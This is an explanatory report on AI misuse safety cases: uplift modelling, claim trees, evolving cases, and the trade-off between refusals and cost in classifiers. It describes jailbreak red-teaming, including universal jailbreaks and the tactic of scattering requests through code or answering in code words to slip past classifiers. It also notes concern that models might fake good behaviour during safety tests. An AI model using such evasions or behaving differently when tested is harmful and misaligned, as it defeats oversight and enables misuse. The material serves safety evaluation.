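| Assistant with safeguards, k = 2 | 0.18D | 0.11D |

The company has set the risk limit, L, at 0.15D. Without safeguards, the assistant's estimated uplift would be more than twice that limit. With them, the assistant passes with a *margin* (the limit minus the estimated uplift) of 0.04D. This limit would be far too high for a real catastrophe, since it allows about one extra success every seven years.

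Suppose that a novice makes three requests a day. If k = 2, then over three months the novice spends 45 days making progress and 45 days evading safeguards, and gets 135 requests answered. The safeguards must therefore delay each answer by a third of a day.

Averaging k across novices can understate the risk. Suppose half the novices face no delay, so that k = 1 and the uplift is 0.33D, while for the other half k = 3 and the uplift is 0.03D. The average k is still 2, but the average uplift is 0.18D, which is over the limit. The company should therefore calculate the risk from each tester's result and then average those risks, rather than average the testers' times first.

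The uplift estimate also depends on whether evasion time keeps accumulating. A universal jailbreak takes time to find, but using it then adds almost no time until a ban or a patch stops it from working. If finding one took two months and evasion took no time afterwards, the uplift in the example would be 0.10D, nearly the same as at k = 2. If finding one took five hours and it kept working, the safeguards would make almost no difference to someone with a month available, and the uplift would be close to 0.33D.

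AISI found that the expert time needed to discover biological misuse jailbreaks rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, but it also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Novices may take much longer than AISI's experts. Even so, spending a few hours on a jailbreak adds little to an attempt that lasts months, unless bans and patches force people to keep starting again. This is why Clymer and colleagues test bans and patches carefully.

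Forecasters have estimated something close to these three situations for a real threat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) asked 46 experts for the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also adopted protections against jailbreaks and the law required synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders. In the uplift model's terms, uplift dropped from 0.95 to 0.1 percentage points. But the experts judged the two measures together, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the drop came from safeguards on the assistant. Screening DNA orders reduces a novice's chance of success with or without AI, but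 doesn't add to evasion time.

### The claim tree

The uplift estimate supports only part of the safety case. The rest of the argument has to show that the estimate covers the right threat, that it errs on the side of caution, and that it will remain valid after release. Clymer and colleagues set the argument out as a tree, in which X is a class of harms and Y is one route to them. (The paper's numbering skips C2.2.1.1.)

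| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| C0: The assistant does not increase the risk of X above the limit | C1, C2 and C3 |
| C1: It could do so only by helping novices along route Y | Experts' reading of the dangerous-capability tests |
| C2: With safeguards in place and procedures followed, risk through Y stays below the limit | C2.1, C2.2 and C2.3 |
| C2.1: The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Its written procedures |
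| C2.2: The evaluations do not understate the risk forecast a month ahead | C2.2.1 to C2.2.4 |
| C2.2.1: The main test does not overstate the safeguards | C2.2.1.2 to C2.2.1.5 |
| C2.2.1.2: The requests are representative | Expert assessment |
| C2.2.1.3: The safeguards tested are no stronger than the real ones | A comparison of the two; only the timing of patches differs |
| C2.2.1.4: The testers are more capable than novices, well resourced and motivated | Hiring, pay and access rules; no training against the testers' methods except through patches |
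| C2.2.1.5: The model behaves in the test as it will in use | An argument that the likely causes of a difference do not apply |
| C2.2.2: The estimate of time lost to bans is cautious | The separate ban test, adjusted by experts |
| C2.2.3: The uplift model does not understate current risk | Expert assessment of its assumptions and inputs |
| C2.2.4: It also bounds the risk over the next month or more if the safeguards suddenly fail | Simulations whose assumptions experts have assessed |
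| C2.3: The forecast risk is below the limit | The uplift estimate |
| C3: The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective | The developer's commitments; no outsider seems likely to want to remove them and be able to |

C1 covers claims 2 and 3 of the small case, C2 covers claim 4, and C2.1 and C3 cover most of claim 5.

The red team's measurements support C2.2.1 and C2.2.2. C1, the choice of requests and the uplift model all rest on expert judgement, so if the experts have misunderstood the threat, better testing cannot make the case sound. C2.1 and C3 depend on what the developer has promised to do. Written procedures are weak evidence that a company will restrict a profitable product within a month. A record of having done so before would be stronger evidence.

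Support for C2.2.1.5 has also weakened since the paper appeared. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues argued that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. By 2026, METR was uncertain whether Anthropic's tests could rule out this ability in Claude Opus 4.6. METR's doubt does not affect the paper's other argument for the claim, that a model is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause this particular harm.

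This case also has more ways to fail than the small one. It has ten claims with no further claims below them, not counting C2.3, which compares two numbers. If each of the ten again has a 95% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 60%, compared with 81% for the small case.

The wording of C0 also needs care, because the paper sometimes refers to the risk the assistant poses and sometimes to the increase in risk, or uplift. In the worked example, the total risk with safeguards is 0.18D, which is above the limit of 0.15D, but the uplift is 0.11D, which is below it. The company has to write down which of the two the limit applies to before it sees the results.

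### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues write that some of the uplift model's six assumptions are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. Some assumptions are easier to make conservative than others.

The model assumes novices can succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt. If experts think a shorter attempt could work, the developer can lower the minimum and include more people in *a*.

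The uplift model also assumes a fixed number of attempts, spread evenly over the year, although an assistant might encourage more people to try. It further assumes that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates three effects: attacks succeed more often, attackers launch more of them, and attackers can reach larger and better-defended victims. The uplift model captures only the higher success rate. In the worked example, if the assistant raised the number of attempts from 10 to 15, the harm with safeguards would be 0.27D and the baseline would stay at 0.07D, so the uplift would be 0.20D, well over the limit. Putting a = 15 into both halves of the formula gives only 0.165D, because it also raises the baseline. A cautious developer would need different values of a with and without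 the assistant, and a higher D if the assistant could make each success more damaging.

The model treats attempts as independent. This assumption matters less for expected harm, because the average number of successes depends only on each novice's chance of success. But a jailbreak shared online could help all ten novices in the same month. Harm in bad years would then be far above the average, and a limit on expected harm doesn't account for that.

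Novices in the model make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. Real people could skip the requests that are hardest to get answered, which would make them more successful than the model predicts. The developer partly allows for this by letting testers start with the easiest requests. Real people could also give up on the assistant and work without it. At k = 6, the formula gives a six-month novice a 1% chance of success, although the same person would have a 2% chance with no assistant. A sensible correction is to use the higher chance, so that strong safeguards cannot appear to make the world safer than it was before the release.

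The remaining assumption is that novices want a fixed number of requests answered each day, and gain nothing from more. Clymer and colleagues advise using the highest plausible number, to be cautious. This is right for the patching test, where a higher number gives testers more use of each jailbreak before a patch. In the formula for p_post, however, a higher number can make the estimate less cautious. Suppose each answer takes a third of a day of evasion. At three requests a day, k is 2. If the developer raises the number to six and leaves p_pre unchanged, a day's progress requires two days of evasion, so k becomes 3 and the estimated risk falls. The lowest plausible number is therefore the cautious choice for this step.

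### A toy model with uncertain inputs

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They kept it simple so that it would be easy to understand, and they advise particular caution when a safety case is sensitive to the model's details. They still think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

The worked example is very sensitive to the experts' estimates of p_pre. The uplift at k = 2 would be 0.02D if the true values were half those estimates, and 0.29D if they were double. The company's margin of 0.04D is small compared with that range.

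An error of this size is realistic. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group had the internet, and the other also had language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before the results came in, the researchers asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

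| Group | Median forecast | Virologists' median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 30% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 40% | 5.2% |

These shares roughly correspond to p_none and p_pre at two months, but they cover only part of an attempt. The typical forecaster expected AI to add 15 percentage points, but the trial found no statistically significant difference. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, although they also expected AI to help more than it did. The trial tested only models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about how much newer ones help.

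Experts have also erred in the other direction, by underestimating AI progress. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched one by April 2025. A developer therefore can't correct expert estimates by always adjusting them in the same direction.

One response is to use ranges. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI ask experts for a most likely value and a confidence interval for each input. The inputs resemble those of Clymer and colleagues: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success at each step, and the damage. They then run many simulations, drawing values from the ranges each time, to produce a distribution of possible risks. A decision-maker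 could then see how likely the uplift is to exceed L, whereas the worked example gives only a single figure, 0.11D. But the ranges still come from experts, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on real harm from AI to check such models against.

The baseline is also uncertain because "no assistant" means only that this developer's assistant is unavailable, and people may still be able to use a competitor's. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for four leading models. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak and put the likely cost above $14,000. Because $14,000 is less than half the $30,000 that a novice in the example safety case might have, the result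 doesn't show that such a person would fail to find one.

A developer could point to the weaker model and argue that its assistant adds almost nothing. In the worked example, if a competitor's model already gave novices the success rates in the p_pre column, the baseline would be 0.40D and the developer's uplift would be zero. Every developer could then pass its own test while the total risk stayed at 0.40D. A developer can avoid this by also reporting its uplift compared with a world that has no capable assistants.

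### The cost of too much caution

Choosing a pessimistic value for each uncertain input can overstate the risk, because small allowances multiply. In the worked example, raising both a and p_pre by 50% increases the uplift at k = 2 from 0.11D to 0.30D, which is twice the limit. If the original estimates were right, the company would withhold a useful product or add safeguards that frustrate legitimate users. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations that are too conservative risk "crying wolf" and placing unnecessary burdens on AI companies. If risk estimates were often too high, senior managers might stop taking them seriously, even when they were correct.

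A high, seemingly cautious estimate of p_none can also make the assistant appear safer, because uplift is measured from that baseline. The forecasters in the laboratory trial overestimated success without AI by a factor of nearly two, which in this model would have led them to underestimate uplift.

It is better to give a best estimate of each input, state the uncertainty, and add one explicit safety margin at the end, so that the decision-maker can see how much caution the result contains. The developer can also make some of the tests less pessimistic. For example, it could give testers requests in the order a novice would need them, which is more realistic but requires more analysis of the threat. The developer also needs to measure how much caution makes the model less useful to users. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) measures usefulness and risk together for biology assistants.

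### Harms that fit the method badly

The method works best when a novice needs many answers over weeks or months. If one or two answers are enough to cause serious harm, a single safeguard failure matters more than the average delay. A classifier that blocks 99% of requests could slow a long project considerably and still let through the only answer someone needs.

It is also less suitable for harms that can be caused in many ways. For network attacks, for instance, no manageable set of requests could represent everything an attacker might ask. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or that closely resemble harmless work. If testers cannot get help with those, they probably cannot get help with the rest. The developer would have to support that inference with evidence or expert judgement, because safeguards can be much stronger for one kind of request than for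 another.

Harms that happen quickly are the hardest cases. C2.1 gives the developer a month to respond when the estimated risk rises towards the limit, which is reasonable only if an attempt to cause harm takes longer than a month. If a jailbreak let someone do large-scale damage within a few days, the developer probably could not update its safeguards in time. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open question.

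## How the case is kept up to date as the system changes

A safety case describes a system as it was when tested. A few weeks later the company may have retrained the model, adjusted a classifier or added a feature, and the evidence would then no longer describe the system in use. Lee and colleagues note that once engineers have validated a conventional system against fixed requirements, the justification largely holds until the next design change or certification cycle. Developers of language models change their products far more often than older industries do.

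An *evolving* case is one that the company revises as the system changes. The writer links each claim to its evidence and labels each piece of evidence with the versions of the model and safeguards that were tested. When someone changes the model or a safeguard, the writer can look up which evidence came from the old version and which claims relied on it. Lee and colleagues propose software that would store numbered versions of the case and link each risk to the measure meant to reduce it and the test results for that measure. The software would update the case automatically with each new round of design or testing.

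The labels are harder to keep accurate for a business that builds its product on another company's model. As Lee and colleagues point out, the supplier may update the model without notice, so the business may unknowingly be running a different system from the one it tested. The business could ask the supplier for a version that won't change, or repeat a small set of tests on a schedule to detect changes.

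### A new tool, traced through the case

Suppose that two months after releasing its small assistant, the company gives it a tool that runs code and returns the output. The model and the safeguards stay the same. The dependency list might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence, and the system it describes | What the tool changes | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: Severe harm is possible by two routes only | A study of harms from an assistant that only writes text | The assistant can now carry out some steps itself | Ask the experts whether this opens a third route |
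| 3: The model cannot give meaningful help with a severe network attack | Hacking tasks, attempted without tools | The model can run its code, see the error and try again | Repeat the tasks with the tool, including on the fine-tuned copy |
| 4: The safeguards make help with a biological weapon hard enough to get | Evasion times, with a classifier that read every answer; experts' estimates of novices' success | A program's output may reach the user without passing the classifier, and calculations may make the help more useful | Test the new path and ask the experts to revise their estimates |
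| 5: Claims 3 and 4 will stay true for six months | A forecast of new techniques; a plan for new jailbreaks | The company has itself added an improvement that the forecast may not have allowed for | Redo the forecast |

The company has to review every claim, but it does not have to start again. For example, the tool is unrelated to identity checks, so the separate test of how long people need to replace a banned account is still valid.

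Claim 4 could fail even if the safeguards work as well as before. In the worked example, the assistant's estimated uplift was 0.11D and the risk limit was 0.15D. If the tool raised the chances of success in the p_pre column by 50% at every length of time, the expected harm with safeguards would rise from 0.18D to 0.27D, and the uplift would rise to 0.20D, which is over the limit. An increase of about 22% in those chances would be enough to bring the uplift to the limit.

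The list works only for dependencies that somebody wrote down. The model had no tools when it attempted the hacking tasks. If the writer had not recorded that, nothing would have connected the new tool to claim 3. Even conditions that seem too obvious to mention are therefore worth recording.

### Indicators and thresholds

The company added the new tool itself, so it knew about that change. Other changes happen outside the company, such as when someone finds a better way to prompt the model. For such changes, Cârlan and colleagues proposed in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (December 2024) that developers monitor indicators, set thresholds for them and partly automate the checks. Lee and colleagues build on this idea by connecting the safety case's claims to live measurements.

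The company can use the uplift model to choose an alarm threshold. In the worked example, the safeguards double the time that any amount of progress takes, so k = 2. Based on interpolation between the figures in the p_pre table, the uplift reaches the limit when k falls to about 1.7, so an alarm at that point would come too late. If the company set the threshold at k = 1.85, the uplift would be about 0.13D when the alarm went off, and half the margin would remain.

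The company can't measure k directly, but it could pay a few testers each week to get a small hidden set of requests answered, and estimate k from the time they need. For claim 3, it could rerun the hacking tasks whenever someone publishes a promising way of prompting or equipping a model. For claim 5, it could record the number of hours between the discovery of a jailbreak and the patch.

Figures from ordinary use are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If the number of banned accounts falls by half, fewer people may be trying to misuse the assistant, or more of them may have learned to avoid detection. Results from small weekly tests vary by chance, so a threshold close to the normal value will set off frequent false alarms. A threshold further away will set off fewer, but the company will learn of a real decline later.

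Software can compare a measurement with its threshold and mark a claim for review. Even if every indicator looks normal, a person has to reconsider from time to time whether the hidden requests still resemble what a malicious user would ask and whether experts have overlooked a new route to harm, because software cannot easily check either.

### Capability buffers

To avoid preparing a new safety case after every small improvement, a developer can build a buffer into the original case by assuming that the model will become somewhat more capable than it was in the tests and showing that it would still be safe. Buhl and colleagues include two such buffers in their sketch of a case. One covers a year of expected gains from better prompting and from *scaffolding*, the software that people build around a model to help it with longer tasks. The other covers additional training, up to about 10%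 of the computation used in *pre-training*, the initial training on a huge body of text. Once the model has gone past these buffers, the developer must prepare a new case.

The first buffer is an amount of progress, and the year is only a forecast of how long that progress will take. If outsiders achieve the expected gains in four months, the buffer lasts only four months. The developer therefore has to keep measuring what people can get the model to do. An expiry date on the case would not be enough, especially since experts have underestimated the pace of AI progress before.

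The second buffer is easier to monitor, because developers can measure how much computation they use. Pre-training the model in the sketch took 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, so 10% would be 10²⁵. But computation is only a rough guide to what a model has learned, and fine-tuning for a particular purpose usually takes a tiny fraction of that amount.

Both buffers suit an inability argument such as claim 3, which depends on how much more capable the model could become. They don't protect claim 4, because a company can weaken a model's refusals with far less training than the second buffer allows, and without making the model more capable.

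### What harmless fine-tuning does to old evidence

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how fine-tuning a model on ordinary material affects its refusals. They used two small models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned each model on two public collections of general questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, with 14,624 pairs in each. Neither collection contained safety-related questions.

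Every run made five passes through the data, and the researchers saved a copy of the model after each pass. They repeated every run five times, each with a different *random seed*, a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. They gave each copy 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a test that covers 44 kinds of harm, and another model judged whether each answer gave substantial help.

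Fine-tuning substantially increased the share of unsafe requests the model fulfilled in every combination of model and data. More passes over the data either increased this share further or left it at the higher level.

The size of the increase also depended on chance. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly, the share was 73% with one random seed and 82% with another. That is a difference of about 40 requests out of 440, though the models had the same training data and settings. Repeated tests of a single model also gave different results, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. One copy of Llama refused an abusive request and criticised the user, then fulfilled the same request on another attempt.

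To find the cause, the researchers also had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. This did much less damage, and after one pass through the Dolly questions the model was slightly safer than before. The harm therefore seems to come mainly from the new content or format of the examples rather than from fine-tuning itself.

The company with the small assistant could therefore invalidate the red-team results behind claim 4 by fine-tuning the model to write better business letters. The classifier would stay the same, but the model's refusals might change, and the testers measured how long it took to get past both together. One reassuring test of the new version would be weak evidence, since a repeat might come out several points worse. Fraser and colleagues recommend multiple runs despite the cost, particularly for showing that one model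 is safer than another. A writer should record the number of runs and the spread of the results next to the average.

The numbers may not apply directly to a frontier product, because the two models are small, the tests were in English, and Llama sometimes counted as complying when its reply was essentially harmless. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini through the company's own online service, the share of fulfilled requests went down. They suspect that OpenAI applies additional safeguards during fine-tuning or when the model answers, but outsiders can't see how the service works. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always make a model less safe, but a developer can find out whether it has only by testing the new version.

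### European duties and OpenAI's rules

The law now requires the largest developers to do some of this updating. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators will presume that a company complies if it follows the EU's Code of Practice. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and recalling models, began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

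In the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories recognise that evaluation is integral to a model's whole lifecycle and that they need to assess continuously whether their safeguards work. According to the law firm BCLP, the main document is a Safety and Security Model Report, which a company must give to the EU's AI Office before it puts a model on the market. Another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, says the company then monitors the model after release, carries out lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points, and repeats the full risk assessment before it updates the report.

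OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company intends to meet these duties and those in California's frontier AI law. OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". These conditions resemble the dependency list of an evolving case, but the framework does not commit OpenAI to linking each one to particular evidence.

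For models under the EU law, OpenAI will carry out a risk assessment and update the Model Report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. OpenAI's examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. The assistant's new tool could fall under the second example, even though the model is unchanged.

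OpenAI will also decide every six months whether to update the report for its most capable models. This is a commitment to consider an update, which is less than a commitment to reassess the risk. OpenAI will not consider one necessary in any of three situations:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
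- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code's definition.

The first exception fits an inability argument better than a control argument. As Fraser and colleagues' results suggest, refusals can weaken while capabilities stay the same, and attackers can improve even when the model doesn't change. OpenAI's general duty to update would still apply in such a case, but only once the company had reasonable grounds for concern, which it might not have unless it had repeated the tests. The lighter evaluations could provide those grounds. OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run them, for instance when it releases an updated model, so how much protection they give depends on how often it runs them.

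### Incidents and the documents they should change

A serious incident is the most direct sign that a claim in the safety case may be false, and the Code requires companies to collect the information they would need to identify that claim. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), from a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, summarises the rules. Companies must look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them. They must notify the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until they resolve the problem, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause.

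With a dependency list, a response team could go from the root cause to the safeguard that failed, then to the evidence for that safeguard and the claims it supports. OpenAI's framework provides part of this link by listing a serious incident as a reason to update the Model Report. Its public description of incident response covers investigation, containment, longer-term fixes and, "if needed", a retrospective, but not a check of the written justification after smaller incidents. Several minor failures of one classifier could undermine claim 4 even if none counted as serious.

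There is some evidence that leading developers often have no system for linking real incidents to their safety documents, even if they have adopted a formal safety framework. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported this in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, citing the summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). For that edition, the institute gathered evidence on seven companies between March and June 2025 and sent them a survey. A panel of experts graded the companies on 33 indicators, one of which covered serious incident reporting and notifying governments.

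The index is indirect evidence for such a specific finding. The institute does not list the link between incidents and documents among its key findings, and its researchers prioritised material that companies had published, so they could have missed a good internal procedure that a company never described in public. Bengio and colleagues also cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that reported on their own practices. Few of them systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in the real world. That agrees with the finding about incidents, but concerns a wider question.

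The Future of Life Institute's newer *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June 2026. It has no direct finding on whether companies connect incidents to their safety documents. The institute found that several companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. It found no procedure at xAI for connecting a breached threshold to a deployment decision. It credited the Chinese company Z.ai with some meaningful incident-response infrastructure, although Z.ai had not published a safety framework that could be updated after an incident.

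All this evidence predates August 2026, when enforcement of the EU rules began. Incident reports to regulators may since have pushed companies to make the connection, but no one has published a measurement of whether they have.

### The cost of upkeep

Suppose the company updates its assistant every two weeks, or 13 times in six months. If a full safeguard test takes 400 hours of skilled testers' time, testing every update would take 5,200 hours. If the company does a 20-hour check on every update and a full test on only the three largest changes, the total is 1,460 hours. This saves nearly three-quarters of the work, but the company then relies on a small test alone to detect any problem in the other ten updates. Fraser and colleagues' results show that small differences between versions are hard to separate from chance.

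The decision about which changes count as major is also open to pressure. The product team will usually want to call a change minor to avoid weeks of testing, and words such as "materially" in OpenAI's framework leave room for this. A company could have the case red team decide, or write down in advance that certain changes, such as any new tool or any fine-tuning, always require a particular test.

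Automation reduces the work of keeping the case current but could make the case easier to ignore. If software inserts each new test result and marks the claim as supported, the document will always look current, even if no one has thought about the argument for a year. Lee and colleagues propose a registry where outside auditors could compare versions and trace changes, but it would not make the company's own engineers read that history. Buhl and colleagues cite critics of safety cases in other industries, who warn that these cases can give a false sense of assurance. An out-of-date case is particularly likely to do so, because it still carries the approval it received when it was accurate.

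The people who change the system will consult the safety case if they cannot release an update without doing so. The company could set its release software to block any update that affects a claim until a named person has reviewed that claim and recorded a decision. The record would show how often reviewers ordered a new test or changed the update. If they approve a hundred updates in a row without doing either, the updates may all have been harmless, or the reviewers may have stopped checking carefully. The company could also test whether reviewers notice planted faults, such as an update that switches off the classifier for one group of users in a test copy of the system.

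## Engineering choices about refusals and other safeguards

Engineers adjust an assistant's refusals much more often than a company releases a new model, usually for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. The bank-theft example from Buhl and colleagues describes such an adjustment, but they do not work through what the team would find in the safety case.

### Refusing questions about bank theft

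Suppose engineers at the company with the small assistant notice that it will explain how to steal from a bank, and propose training it to refuse. They first check whether any claim depends on this refusal, and find that none does. Claim 4 relies on refusals, but only refusals about biological weapons. Claim 3, about network attacks, relies on the model's inability, so it would hold even if the assistant refused nothing.

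They then ask whether the harm is within the case's scope. Stealing from a bank could mean holding up a branch, copying customers' cards or breaking into the systems that banks use to pay each other. Claim 1 covers only severe harm, so the case doesn't address robbery or card fraud. An attack on payments between banks could be severe, and falls under the network-attack route in claim 2. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. The classifiers don't cover general financial crime, but they treat security testing of payment networks and interbank messaging as high-risk.

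Other safeguards may already cover the requests. Under claim 3, the model doesn't need to refuse requests about attacks on payment systems for now, but it would need to if later tests showed that it had become capable. The classifier probably doesn't catch questions about ordinary theft, because the company trained it to recognise questions about weapons. The engineers should check this by sending it questions about bank theft.

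The change would also affect legitimate users. A bank's fraud investigator, a crime novelist and a customer who wants to protect her savings may all ask how thieves empty accounts. Such questions are rare, so a test on ordinary traffic would include few of them. The team could instead collect 200 such questions and count how many the retrained model refuses. If it refuses 30, then 15% of the people with a good reason to ask would get no answer.

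The safety case is most useful for deciding which tests to rerun. Fine-tuning on one subject can weaken refusals on others, so the company would have to repeat at least the 20-hour check for claim 4, even though no claim concerns bank theft. Alternatively, it could leave the model unchanged and add a separate classifier that blocks only questions about bank theft. The classifier could not unblock any requests, so the old evasion times would still be a cautious estimate.

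Whether to refuse questions about ordinary theft is a product policy decision, based on the company's acceptable-use rules, the law and its customers' needs. An assistant for bank staff and one for schoolchildren could reasonably differ. If the safety case makes no claim about such questions, engineers should not treat that as approval to answer them. The writer of the case should not add a claim for every harm the company dislikes, because each claim needs evidence and upkeep. If the team notes that it made the decision on policy grounds, a later incident team will not have to search the safety case for evidence it does not contain.

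### What a wider margin is worth

Suppose the engineers propose more refusal training on biological weapons, which is central to claim 4. In the worked example, this would raise k, the factor by which safeguards slow a novice down, from 2 to 3. A novice who spends six months would get as far as someone who spends two months without safeguards. The expected harm would be 10 × D × (0.5 × 0.002 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.03), or 0.10D a year. Subtracting the baseline of 0.07D leaves an uplift of 0.03D.

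| | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift | 0.11D | 0.03D |
| Margin below the limit of 0.15D | 0.04D | 0.12D |
| Uplift if novices' chances of success are 50% higher than estimated | 0.20D | 0.08D |
| Uplift if they are twice as high | 0.29D | 0.13D |
| Increase in those chances that would bring uplift to the limit | 22% | 120% |

Both versions are within the limit, so the case permits either. The wider margin at k = 3 protects the company against errors in its estimates, since the experts could have underestimated novices' chances by half without the uplift exceeding the limit. It also leaves more room for safeguards to weaken, since the uplift reaches the limit when k falls to about 1.7, a loss of 15% from k = 2 but 43% from k = 3. Even if every estimate is right, expected harm is 0.08D a year lower at k = 3.

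The extra training would also make the assistant wrongly refuse more requests. Suppose it receives 2 million legitimate requests a day, and the training raises the share it refuses from 0.1% to 0.4%. That is 6,000 more wrongful refusals a day, or about 2.2 million a year. If D is $1 billion, the reduction in expected harm is worth $80 million a year, or about $37 for each additional wrongful refusal. The training looks worthwhile if a wrongful refusal costs the average user less than that. But if novices make one attempt every ten years instead of ten a year, the figure drops to 37 cents, and the training could easily stop being worthwhile.

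A pass or fail verdict can't settle this, because the risk limit is the highest uplift the company will accept and doesn't determine how much the company should give up to go lower. A version with an uplift of 0.149D would also pass. If engineers treat the limit as a target, they have a reason to relax refusals until almost no margin is left, because users complain about refusals and nobody notices a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. Requiring a minimum margin would help with errors in the estimates, but it amounts to a stricter limit, and the company would still have to decide how much to give up to go below it.

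The company therefore needs to decide how many wrongful refusals it would accept to reduce expected harm by a given amount, and the decision-maker should preferably set this rate before seeing the results. If D is a number of deaths, setting the rate is a moral judgement that engineers shouldn't make alone. The returns also diminish. Going from no safeguards to k = 2 removes 0.22D of uplift, and going to k = 3 removes another 0.08D. Only 0.03D then remains, so another round of training that caused as many wrongful refusals would be much harder to justify.

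### Refusals, cost and robustness in two generations of classifiers

Anthropic's researchers have measured these trade-offs for two generations of classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers trained on example conversations, which a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One classifier checks users' requests, and the other checks the assistant's answers as it writes them. Listing permitted topics as well as forbidden ones helped to limit wrongful refusals.

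The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In none of their 113 reports had they got all ten questions answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, which is far too much for a real product.

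A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. The paper reports no human red-teaming of this version. The system that underwent thousands of hours of testing is therefore not the one with the low refusal rate, and a safety case that cited both results for the same product would be misleading. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty on the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

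Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a request through a long text, such as a computer program, or have the model answer in code words, which looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore tried a classifier that reads the answer together with the request. It was more robust but used 50% more computation. To reduce this, they screened traffic first with a check that needs less computation. In the final system, this check is a *probe*, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, which sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

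| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Here, a jailbreak counts as serious if it gets more than five of eight weapons questions answered in at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model.

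The computation required fell substantially, and the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% of traffic with the older pair of classifiers in the table to 0.05%. Anthropic reports a larger drop of 87% because it compares the new rate with the 0.38% from January 2025.

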